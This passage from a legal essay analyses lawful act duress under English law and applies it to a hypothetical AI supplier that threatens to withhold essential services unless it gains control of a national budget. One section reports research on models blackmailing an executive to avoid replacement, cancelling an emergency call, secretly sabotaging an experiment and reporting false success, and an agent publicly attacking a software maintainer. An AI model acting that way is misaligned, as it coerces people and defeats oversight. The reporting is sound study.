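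Both judges also gave certainty as a reason for keeping the doctrine narrow. Lord Burrows wrote that English law has a long-standing reputation for clear rules on commercial contracts and could lose it if lawful act duress became too wide or too vague. Times Travel's barrister, Philip Shepherd, had proposed that judges weigh a range of factors in each case, as the UK Supreme Court had recently decided to do for contracts tainted by illegality. Lord Burrows rejected this proposal, and Lord Hodge agreed, because the law on illegality had decades of bad rules to clear away, whereas lawful act duress was new and could develop case by case.

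Both judges were also cautious because of competition law. They quoted an Australian textbook by James Edelman and Elise Bant, which warns that a wider doctrine would interfere with statutes that draw complicated lines between lawful and unlawful commercial behaviour. A judge in a duress case might undo a contract that the competition rules allow.

### Lord Burrows's two conditions

Lord Burrows accepted most of this. He agreed that a demand made out of commercial self-interest is generally justified, and that lawful act duress covers rare exceptions. But he wanted a more definite rule for recognising them.

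Lord Burrows's rule for waivers has two conditions. The threatening party must have deliberately created or increased the other party's vulnerability to the demand, and it must have made the demand in bad faith. A demand for a waiver is made in bad faith when the threatening party has no defence to the claim it wants waived and does not genuinely believe it has one. Lord Burrows thought Ting had clearly met both conditions. He was prepared to assume that the shipowners in *The Cenk Kaptanoglu* had too, although the arbitrators had made no finding about their honesty.

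The airline met the condition about vulnerability. Lord Burrows thought that by suddenly cutting Times Travel's ticket allocation, it had done more than just use its monopoly. But Times Travel could not show that the airline had made its demand in bad faith, because of Warren J's findings about what the airline believed.

Lord Burrows limited bad faith demands to those that concern an existing legal right. He did so because the wider rule that David Richards had stated in the Court of Appeal would, taken literally, cover nearly every negotiation. Under that rule, a contract is voidable if someone uses lawful pressure to get something they do not honestly believe they are entitled to. A seller who refuses to part with goods for less than £10,000 does not believe that the buyer already owes £10,000, because the seller will be entitled to the money only if the buyer agrees.

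Paul Davies and William Day had pointed out in 2020 that the rule does not work for waivers either. The useful question was whether the airline believed it owed the commission. It would make little sense to ask whether it believed it was entitled to the waiver, because anyone is normally free to accept a contractual promise, including a promise to drop a claim.

Because the claim already existed, a judge can examine whether the airline owed the money before the negotiation began, and what the airline believed about it. If the airline knew it owed the money and used pressure to get rid of the claim, it acted dishonestly, unlike someone who merely asks a high price. Without an existing right, a judge would have nothing to measure that dishonesty against.

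The supplier in the test case wants authority it has never had, rather than payment of a debt or the government's agreement to drop a claim. Lord Burrows's conditions, as he framed them, do not cover such a demand, though he said later judges could cautiously identify other kinds of unjustified demand.

Shepherd objected that the test would be too easy to evade, because the airline had only to say that it believed it had a defence. Lord Burrows accepted that the victim has to prove bad faith, but said that a judge need not take the defendant's word about what it believed. The more unreasonable the supposed belief, the more evidence the judge will want, and a defendant whose belief is plainly unreasonable may in practice have to produce evidence that it was sincere. He added that the law on settling disputed claims already depends on whether people honestly believe their claims.

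### If the supplier had known it was in the wrong

The two approaches give the same answer on the real facts of both English cases. They give different answers if one fact changes.

Lord Burrows thought that CTN would have recovered its £17,000 if Gallaher had known all along that CTN owed nothing for the stolen cigarettes. He found support in Steyn's emphasis on Gallaher's honesty, and in a leading textbook which said that Gallaher would then have extorted the money. It did not matter to him that Gallaher had done nothing to make CTN more vulnerable. Gallaher must have known how exposed its monopoly left CTN, and it would then have been lying about the debt.

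Lord Hodge thought that CTN would still have lost. He conceded that Steyn might well have decided otherwise, but thought that decision would have been wrong. To win, CTN would have needed to show that Gallaher had used bad faith or similarly reprehensible means to put CTN in a weak position, or that the deal was an unconscionable bargain.

If the airline had known that it owed Times Travel the commission, Lord Burrows would have set the waiver aside. Lord Hodge would still have upheld it, because the airline would only have used its position as a monopoly supplier.

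Neither judge needed to answer these questions to decide the appeal, because Times Travel had not proved bad faith. But three other judges agreed with Lord Hodge, so a business in Times Travel's position cannot expect to win just by proving that the supplier was dishonest about what it owed.

Lord Hodge rejected the bad faith demand as a sufficient test for several reasons. If the supplier had falsely claimed that CTN owed the money, CTN would have known the claim was false and paid because it needed credit. He could not see what principle made this duress when demanding an exorbitant price for a new contract was not.

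Lord Hodge thought the same about waivers. Both judges accepted that the airline could have refused to renew Times Travel's contract unless the agency paid a large sum. Lord Hodge seems to have reasoned that if the airline could demand £1.2 million in cash, it is hard to see why it could not demand that Times Travel give up a claim worth £1.2 million.

He also doubted that the test would be much use in practice. Companies often start disputes without a clear idea of their legal rights, in the hope of a better settlement. Their lawyers may give them a percentage chance of winning, which makes it hard to say whether they believe in the claim. A victim would have to prove that the other side knew it had no case, and few victims could do that.

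Lord Burrows answered that there is a principled difference between demanding a waiver and demanding a high price. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim about an existing right is dishonest, while someone who charges a high price for a new contract is not. He also thought Lord Hodge's approach would create more uncertainty than his own. Lord Hodge required "illegitimate means" that need not be unlawful, and Lord Burrows did not think words like "reprehensible" and "unconscionable" gave businesses enough guidance. Lord Hodge had also mentioned bad faith, without explaining what he meant by it or how it fitted with his rejection of a general duty of good faith. Shmilovits's later article, *Shades of Legality*, calls the court's definition of illegitimate pressure question-begging.

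Lord Burrows also objected that the airline's conduct looked like the manoeuvring that Lord Hodge himself said could be duress. The airline had withheld more than £1.2 million that it owed Times Travel, cut the company's ticket allocation, and then demanded a waiver. The monopoly had already put Times Travel in a weak position, but Lord Burrows did not see why that should make its claim less deserving than a stronger company's.

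Lord Hodge is right that a waiver can cost a business as much as a cash payment. But a debt is worth very little if a powerful debtor can make the creditor cancel it whenever their contract comes up for renewal. Times Travel had already earned its commission, and the airline's freedom to choose whom it did business with in future does not seem a good reason to let it avoid paying, at least if it knew it owed the money.

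Proving what a company believed is often difficult, but judges also have to do it in fraud cases. The harder problem for Lord Hodge is that an airline that knew it owed the commission would have been knowingly breaking its contract, as well as making a dishonest demand. It would have been withholding a very large sum from a small business that depended on it, while cutting the supply the business needed to survive. The shipowners in *The Cenk Kaptanoglu* had also broken a contract before they asked for a waiver. Unlike the airline, they had also misled the charterers, and Lord Hodge's approach seems to make that difference decisive.

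## Could an AI system make such a threat, and whose threat would it be in law?

People made the threats in all of these cases: a bank's representatives, a former company chairman and an airline's managers. In the test case, the ultimatum might come from an AI system that no employee had told to send one. English law would treat the company behind the system as the party to the contract, because an AI system cannot be a party. It is harder to say how a court would find bad faith when no person chose the words.

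The question arises only if a government depends on an AI service that it cannot quickly replace, and the system or its owner uses that dependence by threatening to withhold the service. Recent events and experiments provide some evidence about both conditions.

### How long it takes to replace an AI supplier

In early 2026 the US military and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The Defense Department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to revoke a $200 million contract or label the company a supply-chain risk. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the military and similar agencies six months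 to phase it out.

That is twice the notice period in the test case, and the work began slowly. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products that US forces were using in Iran. Air Force Times reported that some military users were delaying the switch, and that others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end.

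The Pentagon had rival suppliers, and the government itself chose when to switch. Even so, three months would have been a tight deadline for replacing Claude. The comparison is rough, because some of the delay came from people who preferred Claude, and because replacing the software that balances an electricity grid is a different job from replacing a language model, and probably a harder one.

Hegseth described the dispute as a kind of coercion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes his promise that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". A March report in Fortune (2026) quoted a Pentagon statement objecting to a vendor restricting the lawful use of a critical capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits concerned broad areas of use and not operational decisions.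 Anthropic insisted on its own terms of supply, as English law generally lets a supplier do, and the government responded by withdrawing its business.

### Cutting off the service

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop providing its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the proposed end date as 12 November, about eleven weeks later, which OpenAI described as the longest notice its contract provided for. The company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Euronext reported that within hours Anthropic said it planned to add computing capacity to support Claude in Cursor.

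OpenAI, like the airline in *Times Travel*, relied on its right to end a contract. But in its notice OpenAI said it had decided to leave and asked for nothing in return for staying, and Cursor immediately had another supplier. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes an account, written by ChatGPT, of an earlier case involving another coding tool, Windsurf. Anthropic reportedly curtailed Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025 because of Windsurf's expected owner.

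A government may also force a supplier to stop providing a service. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Siddiqui (2026) explained in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in the world to be sure of complying. The government was worried about a flaw that could let people bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the flaw minor. It had released the models only three days earlier, so probably few customers had come to depend on them. But a country that runs its hospitals on a foreign AI system depends on the supplier's government as well as on the supplier.

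Something similar happened with ordinary software in July 2025. After the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake, Microsoft suspended services to the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month.

The nearest reported parallel to the test case involves Starlink, the satellite internet service on which Ukraine's army relied. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators seeking access to Ukraine's critical minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, said the report was false. If the report was right, a government was using a private company's service to bargain for something unrelated to the service.

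### Models that resorted to blackmail

People made all of these decisions. The main evidence that an AI system might make a threat on its own comes from simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers had each of 16 models monitor email at a fictional company, where it could read everything and send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then came across emails showing that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive called Kyle Johnson would replace it that day with a system that shared this outlook. Other emails showed that Johnson was having an affair.

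The researchers made blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that anyone who took over from Johnson would agree with him. They ran each model 100 times. They also tried a version with no conflict over goals, in which the new system would do the same job better, so the planned replacement was the only apparent motive for blackmail. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of runs in which the model attempted blackmail.

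| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both motives, no model attempted blackmail. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

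In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 never mentioned the affair. It wrote to Johnson that he had personal considerations that deserved careful thought, and that they should talk before anyone made an irreversible decision. In its written reasoning, it listed plausible deniability as an advantage of this wording. The finance company's hints in the Wetton case were similarly indirect, and they were enough for Porter J to set the guarantee aside.

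A more extreme version came closer to withholding an essential service. Johnson was stuck in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65 per cent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. The researchers called this scenario extremely contrived.

The main tests were artificial too. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged, in remarks that Fortune (2025) quoted, that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real workplaces usually offer other options. They knew of no real case of this behaviour. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. The artificial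 setting may therefore have lowered the blackmail rates, rather than raised them by leading the models to play along, though a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it produced its answer.

Newer models do better on these particular tests, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on them. They also searched for other failures and describe those they found. In one simulation, a research team at an AI company was about to run an experiment to which its AI agent had objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that the experiment had been a success. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though many changed or delayed the work without permission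 and told the team. Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario while testing it on certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures don't reliably show which model is safest.

They also mention an incident outside the laboratory. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code that an autonomous AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the code.

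AI systems can therefore produce threats that nobody asked for, and one has tried to coerce a real person. We can't tell from this evidence how likely a system is to threaten to withhold a service that a country depends on. In the blackmail tests, the models were trying to avoid replacement, which is a much smaller demand than authority over a national budget.

### Dependence without a threat

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could also lose control without anyone threatening them. Economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and staff offices. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and those that hold back from using AI lose out to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues think existing trends and incentives could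 lead to catastrophe even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile system.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection has some force against predictions about humanity as a whole. It matters less for a single government, which could come to depend on its supplier by renewing a convenient contract several times, even if AI never improved again.

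A minister who hands more decisions to an AI system each year because it makes them well has not given in to pressure, so the government cannot use duress to set aside its contracts with the supplier. Duress becomes relevant only when someone uses the government's dependence on the system to make a demand. By then the government may have very little choice left, and the supplier may have done nothing improper to bring that about.

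### The owner is the party to the contract

No reported English decision applies lawful act duress to a threat by an AI system, so the answer depends on more general rules. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties. These commonly include the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies have legal personality, but AI systems do not. Someone harmed by an AI system must therefore find a human being or a company to hold responsible.

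On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms that starts from the same premise. According to Freshfields, the taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with such harms without a wholly new set of rules for AI.

The Law Commission worries about "liability gaps", where an AI system causes harm and nobody is legally responsible. One company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may run it, and it may be unclear which of them owed the victim a duty of care. This is less of a problem in a duress case. The government in the test case wants to get out of a contract, and the contract names the other party.

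Companies also make contracts through software without knowing about each one. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) discusses a 2007 English decision about a program that quoted prices to insurance brokers and issued policies automatically. The judge held that the insurer had to honour a policy it did not yet know about, because the insurer had invited brokers to use the program to make contracts.

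By the same reasoning, if the supplier in the test case lets its system negotiate renewals, the system's offer is the supplier's offer. When the same sentence contains both an offer and a threat, it would be strange if the offer bound the supplier but the threat did not count as the supplier's.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement supports this by analogy. A&O Shearman reports that there may be liability for a chatbot's negligent or even fraudulent misstatement if the chatbot made it on a company's behalf or the company adopted it. The comparison is imperfect because, as the Taskforce explains on its website, the statement deals with non-deliberate harm. But a threat, like a misstatement, is something one party communicates to influence another's decision, and there seems to be no good reason to attribute the two differently.

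### When the system acts against its owner's wishes

The system might have demanded authority over the budget on its own initiative, and the supplier might have been content to renew on the old terms. The government's best response would then be to call the supplier, because the threat ends if the supplier's managers withdraw the demand and can still control their system.

A contract that transfers authority over a national budget is unlikely to go unnoticed, as an insurance policy might. Lawyers would argue over the text, and the supplier's directors would find out what their system had asked for, and how, before anyone signed. If the directors then sign, they adopt the demand. The supplier might object that it never gave the system power to make contracts. In that case there is no contract until someone with that power accepts the terms, and that person will probably know where the terms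 came from.

Arguing that the system acted alone may not help the supplier much in other claims either. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for the harm it causes.

The government might have a stronger claim against a supplier that had lost control of its system than against one that had planned the threat. The freedom not to renew the contracts belongs to the supplier. If the supplier wants to carry on, and its system threatens to shut down the grid before the contracts have ended, the system is threatening to put the supplier in breach. That would be a threat of unlawful action, so the government would not have to rely on lawful act duress.

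### Threats from outside the contract

The system might also press the government to sign with somebody else, such as a separate company that would manage the budget. English courts are wary of undoing a contract because of what an outsider did, since the other party may be innocent. In *Talbot v Von Boris* (1911), a wife said her husband had forced her to sign promissory notes. The Court of Appeal held her to them because she had not shown that the person she had promised to pay knew about the duress.

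A contract can sometimes be set aside even if the other party did not know of the threat. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), a husband misled his wife into using their home as security for his company's debts. The House of Lords released her because the bank should have realised something might be wrong and had not taken reasonable steps to make sure she understood what she was signing. That case concerned a false statement, but lawyers generally expect courts to take the same approach to duress.

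A company that suddenly receives control of a country's budget would find it hard to claim that it had no reason to ask questions. Its position would be worse if it had arranged the threat or if the system's owner had acted on its behalf, because a court would then treat the threat as the company's own.

In the reported Starlink talks, by contrast, the US government would have been a party to the minerals deal and so would itself have been making the threat, while the service belonged to a company outside the deal. A court could easily attribute the threat to the government, but it would have to ask whether the government was legally free to have the service cut off.

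### Finding bad faith in software

Whether a demand is made in bad faith, in Lord Burrows's sense, depends on what the party making it believed about an existing claim. The supplier in the test case might make such a demand if it also wanted the government to drop a claim over past power cuts. Manoeuvring also has a mental element, because the supplier must have deliberately put the government in a weak position. The Law Commission explains that when the law requires knowledge, a person must have that knowledge, and what the AI system "knew" is irrelevant.

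*Quoine*, which concerned mistake, is the leading case on the state of mind behind a contract made by software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers that keep a market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to make matching changes to the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped working properly, which left few orders on the exchange. Quoine's systems then began closing out positions at the best price available for two customers who had borrowed to trade.

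The best price available came from the trading software of a company called B2C2. One of the company's directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed it to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it had too little market data to work from. That price was about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

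Quoine argued that the contracts were not binding because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about or ought to have known about. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he set the price to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, so the contracts stood.

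The majority's reasoning also covers a person who learns of the mistake after the software is programmed but before the contract is made, and who leaves the software running to exploit it. This part of the reasoning applies well to the test case, where the supplier's staff would have weeks to learn what their system was demanding.

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented and would have let Quoine set the contracts aside. He wrote that computers "are outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think that people who trade through them accept the result of every malfunction. He would have asked what B2C2 would have believed if it had known the circumstances at the time of the trades. The answer was easy, because its staff emailed Quoine about a "[m]ajor Quoine database breakdown" as soon as they saw the trades the next morning.

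The majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, so that it always gave the same output for the same input. Looking at the programmer's intentions makes sense when the program can do only what the programmer laid down. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 3 attempted blackmail in 51 of 100 runs of the same prompt, and no programmer had chosen whether it would do so in any given run. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) thought the case would have been much harder if B2C2's software had set its own price limits. It also quoted Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court judge, who was confident that courts used to finding the governing mind of a company would manage when machines raised the same problem.

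Lord Mance's approach suits such systems better because it does not require anyone to have planned the output. In a duress case, a court would ask what the supplier's managers would have believed about the government's claim if they had known that the system was demanding that the government waive it. A supplier could not gain by staying ignorant. The drawback is that the court would judge the supplier on a belief it never held, whereas the judges in *Times Travel* looked at what the airline actually believed.

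There may be better evidence than there was in *Times Travel*. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of the models that blackmailed Johnson first wrote that doing so was unethical. Such a record does not prove what the supplier believed, but an employee who reads it and lets the system carry on has no good claim to innocence. Lord Mance observed that judges treat people who deliberately shut their eyes to the obvious as if they knew it.

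The difficult case is a supplier that honestly did not know. The Law Commission gives an example from criminal law. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and the system learns that it sells more by making false statements. Nobody at the company reads the messages, so it may be impossible to prove that the company knew about the false statements, or even that it was reckless.

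An AI system could also manoeuvre a government into dependence without anyone at the supplier intending it. A supplier might tell its system to win as much business as possible. Over several years the system might recommend one upgrade after another, each sensible in itself, until the government could not run its grid without the system. On the existing cases, it would be hard to call this deliberate.

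A court could answer that undoing a contract is not a punishment. English law already lets people undo a contract they entered because of the other side's false statement, even if the other side honestly believed it, because it is unfair to keep what one gained by the statement. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier whose system had done the manoeuvring. This would be a new step, though, and Lord Hodge and Lord Burrows wanted lawful act duress to depend on seriously wrong behaviour.

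### If AI systems could make contracts themselves

These difficulties arise because the law has to find a person behind the system. The Law Commission discusses the radical alternative of giving some AI systems legal personality. India has granted a form of it to temples, and New Zealand to a river. Legal personality for AI systems would give victims someone to sue, and might encourage the systems to avoid causing harm. But developers might use the systems to shield themselves from liability, and a system would need its own money to be worth suing. The Law Commission makes no recommendation, and doubts whether any current system is advanced enough.

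Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), support a version of the idea for a different reason. They worry that a capable AI system whose goals conflict with ours has little to lose by attacking people first, because they may switch it off or change its goals at any time. People have the same reason to attack it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs. Both sides could then profit from trade and would have more to lose by fighting.

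Under their proposal, the threat in the test case would be the system's own, and a court would have to decide what the system believed. The right to make contracts normally includes the freedom to refuse them. If the law gave an AI system that freedom on the same terms as a company, the system could lawfully refuse to renew an essential service unless it got what it asked for. The government, like Times Travel, would have to show that this was more than hard bargaining.

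## Would a demand for control count as illegitimate pressure?

To escape the bargain in the test case, the government would have to establish all three elements of economic duress, and two of them should be easy to establish. The first is that it has no reasonable alternative to signing, because no replacement can be ready before the hospitals and the grid lose the service. The second is causation. In economic cases the victim generally has to show that it would not have signed but for the pressure, as Lord Justice Leggatt explained in the High Court's *Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Saeed Bin Shakhboot Al Nehayan v Kent* (2018). No government would give up its budget for a renewal it could have had anyway. In *Times Travel* the airline did not dispute either point.

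The difficult question is whether the pressure is illegitimate, which depends on what the supplier has done. The table gives the likely result for five versions of the test case under the two approaches in the UK Supreme Court, with the supporting paragraphs of the judgment. None of the cases the judges reviewed involved a demand for public authority, so these results are predictions based on what they wrote about other demands.

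| What the supplier does | Lord Hodge | Lord Burrows |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to renew unless it gets the authority | No duress, because a monopoly supplier may set onerous terms: paras 44 and 57 | No duress, because the demand concerns no existing right: para 125 |
| Cuts capacity sharply, as the contract allows, and then makes the demand | No duress, because a lawful cut is only a use of bargaining power: para 57 | No duress. The cut makes the government more vulnerable, but the demand still concerns no existing right: paras 113 and 125 |
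| Builds dependence with false assurances that a replacement will be available | Probably duress, because the manoeuvring is reprehensible: paras 17, 18 and 59 | No duress under his present rule, though later judges could extend it: paras 125 and 135 |
| Also demands the waiver of a claim it knows is good | No duress without reprehensible manoeuvring: paras 54 and 57 | Duress, if the supplier deliberately created or increased the vulnerability: paras 112 and 136 |
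| Threatens to report an official's crime | Probably duress: para 4 | Probably duress: paras 88 to 90 |

### A bare refusal to renew

Lord Hodge wrote that a monopoly supplier can impose onerous terms, such as a premium, as a condition of doing business. He set no upper limit. A court following this approach would treat the AI supplier's refusal to renew much like the airline's, however much the supplier wanted in return.

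The government could reply that demanding authority over a national budget is different from demanding a premium. The usual justification for a demand is commercial self-interest, and a company that wants to decide how a country spends its money is not obviously acting out of commercial self-interest. But a demand can lack that justification without being unconscionable, and Lord Hodge wanted courts to be cautious about going beyond the five successful cases.

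Lord Burrows's test does not help the government, for a different reason. The test depends on an existing right, but the AI supplier is openly asking for something new. It does not claim that the budget already belongs to it, and it is not trying to get rid of a debt. Finding out exactly what the supplier believed would not help a judge, because there is no existing right for the supplier to have been honest or dishonest about.

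The supplier does not deny the government's existing authority over its own budget. Asking for that authority is no more dishonest than offering to buy a house from its owner. The result might change if the supplier falsely insisted that an old contract already gave it power over hospital spending, since that would be a dishonest claim to an existing right. A supplier that lied about already having a small power could therefore be in a worse legal position than one that openly demanded a much larger one.

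### Cutting capacity first

Suppose the supplier first uses a clause in the contract to cut the system's capacity by four fifths, as the airline cut Times Travel's tickets, and hospitals have to go back to scheduling operations by hand. Lord Hodge wrote that reducing supply in a way the contract allows is not illegitimate pressure without something more. Timothy Pilkington and David Winterton, whose reading Garske adopts, think manoeuvring is illegitimate where it results substantially from unlawful or dishonest conduct. A cut that the contract permits is neither unlawful nor dishonest, so it would not meet their test.

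The government could argue that disrupting hospitals is more reprehensible than withholding plane tickets. Lord Hodge said that courts consider the circumstances of the party under threat, but the strength of this argument depends largely on how the law treats threats to life. Lord Burrows would accept that the supplier had deliberately made the government more vulnerable, but would still find no bad faith demand.

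### False assurances about a replacement

The government has a better case if the supplier lied to get into this position. Suppose its managers promised for two years to hand over everything a rival would need to take over the service, never meaning to do so, and the government cancelled its own backup system because it believed them. This resembles *The Cenk Kaptanoglu*, where the charterers trusted the owners and so did not look for another ship. As Garske points out, nobody found that the owners' assurances were a binding promise, so the government would not need one either.

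Lord Hodge described the two successful business cases as combining reprehensible manoeuvring with the waiver of a claim that the victim already had, and this government is not waiving a claim. But a waiver does not seem to be essential, because he also accepted that CTN might have won its case about the stolen cigarettes if Gallaher had manoeuvred it in bad faith, even though Gallaher was demanding money. Gallaher claimed that CTN already owed the money, however, so a court would have to go further to cover a demand for new authority.

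An Australian case suggests that the step is not large. In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a wealthy property developer told his fiancée eleven days before their wedding that he would marry her only if she signed a prenuptial agreement. Her family had already travelled from Eastern Europe. The High Court of Australia held that he had unconscientiously taken advantage of her, but did not decide whether this was also lawful act duress. Garske argues that it was, because leaving the demand so late was a dishonest way of cornering her. Calling the delay dishonest may stretch the word, but a supplier that lied about a replacement would clearly be dishonest.

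The government probably could not rely on misrepresentation to undo the new contract. By the time it signs, it knows that no replacement is coming, and it signs for that reason.

### Adding a waiver

Now suppose a fault in the system blacked out several cities last winter, and the supplier's lawyers have advised that it has no defence to the government's claim for damages. The new contract transfers authority over the budget and also cancels that claim.

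Lord Burrows's test can now apply because there is an existing right. He would probably find duress if the supplier had also deliberately made the government more vulnerable, for instance by cutting capacity. Garske thinks this extra condition was never really necessary, because Lord Burrows would have found duress in CTN's case without it if Gallaher had been dishonest. But that example concerned a demand for payment, and Lord Burrows included both conditions for waivers in his summary of the law.

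The consequences would be odd. Times Travel tried to rescind its whole new agreement, not just the waiver clause. If the government did the same, it could get its budget back because the supplier had also tried to avoid paying damages. A better-advised supplier would leave out the waiver, pay the damages and keep the budget.

Lord Hodge would find no duress here unless the supplier had used reprehensible means to manoeuvre the government into a vulnerable position. Garske agrees, writing that even if the airline had known it owed the commission, the real cause of Times Travel's predicament would have been its earlier consent to a one-sided contract. A supplier could make the same point about a government that accepted three months' notice. The earlier consent explains how the weaker party became vulnerable, but it gives little reason to let the stronger party escape a debt it knows it owes.

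### Reporting an official's crime

Finally, suppose that while processing payments, the system finds evidence that the finance minister has taken bribes. The supplier tells the minister it will go to the police unless the government signs.

Both judges accepted that using knowledge of a crime in this way can be duress. Lord Hodge described the category as covering crimes by the claimant or the claimant's close family, but the claimant here would be the government, not the minister. The Wetton case helps here because the guarantee came from a family company, while the threat worked on Percy Wetton, who signed for it.

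The minister's guilt should not prevent the supplier's threat from counting as duress. In *Al Saif Group v Cable* (2022), Mr Justice Griffiths doubted that a threat to prosecute could be duress if its purpose was to recover money that the guilty person already owed, although he accepted that it might be on extreme facts, such as a particularly terrifying threat. But the minister's crime does not create a debt to the supplier, and it certainly does not entitle the supplier to public authority.

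Garske describes an Australian case, *Tsarouhi v Tsarouhi* (2009), that depended on this difference. A wife who had unlawfully withdrawn money from a joint home loan agreed to a settlement under threat of prosecution. The judge held that she could undo the settlement, emphasising that it covered more than she justly owed.

### What is normal or reasonable

The government loses the simplest version of the test case because neither Supreme Court test allows a judge to find duress solely on the ground that a demand for new terms goes too far, though several rival tests would allow it.

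Hugh Beale, editor of the textbook *Chitty on Contracts*, suggested that a lawful threat may be improper if the demand goes "substantially beyond what is normal or legitimate in commercial arrangements". Warren J applied this test when Times Travel won at trial. The government would probably win under it too, since suppliers normally ask for higher prices or longer contracts rather than control of the customer's finances. But lenders sometimes want a say in how a borrower spends, so much would depend on whether the judge compared the demand to a supplier's or a lender's.

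What is normal can also change. If several AI suppliers obtained terms like these, the next could describe them as ordinary practice. Beale's test also refers to what is legitimate, which is what the judge is trying to decide. Lord Burrows thought the test would make contracts too uncertain. Beale saw this danger and warned that a careless approach could turn common business threats, such as a threat of a lawful strike, into duress.

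Leggatt tried to make the test more precise in *Al Nehayan*. Sheikh Tahnoon and a businessman, Kent, jointly owned hotel and travel companies that were close to collapse in April 2012. The sheikh would not put in more money, and Kent faced bankruptcy and possibly a criminal conviction over unpaid cheques. Kent signed a promissory note and an agreement to separate their interests. Leggatt thought this was lawful act duress, although, as Lord Burrows later noted, the decision did not depend on that point.

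Leggatt took his test from the crime of blackmail, which depends on what the person making the demand believed, but he replaced those beliefs with objective standards. A lawful threat would be illegitimate if there were no reasonable grounds for the demand and if reasonable and honest people would not consider the threat a proper way to reinforce it. It is hard to imagine reasonable grounds for a software supplier to demand control of a country's budget, or honest people who would approve of stopping hospital systems to get it. A smaller demand would be harder to judge, because a supplier that is held responsible for blackouts has some reason to want a say in what the government spends on maintaining the grid.

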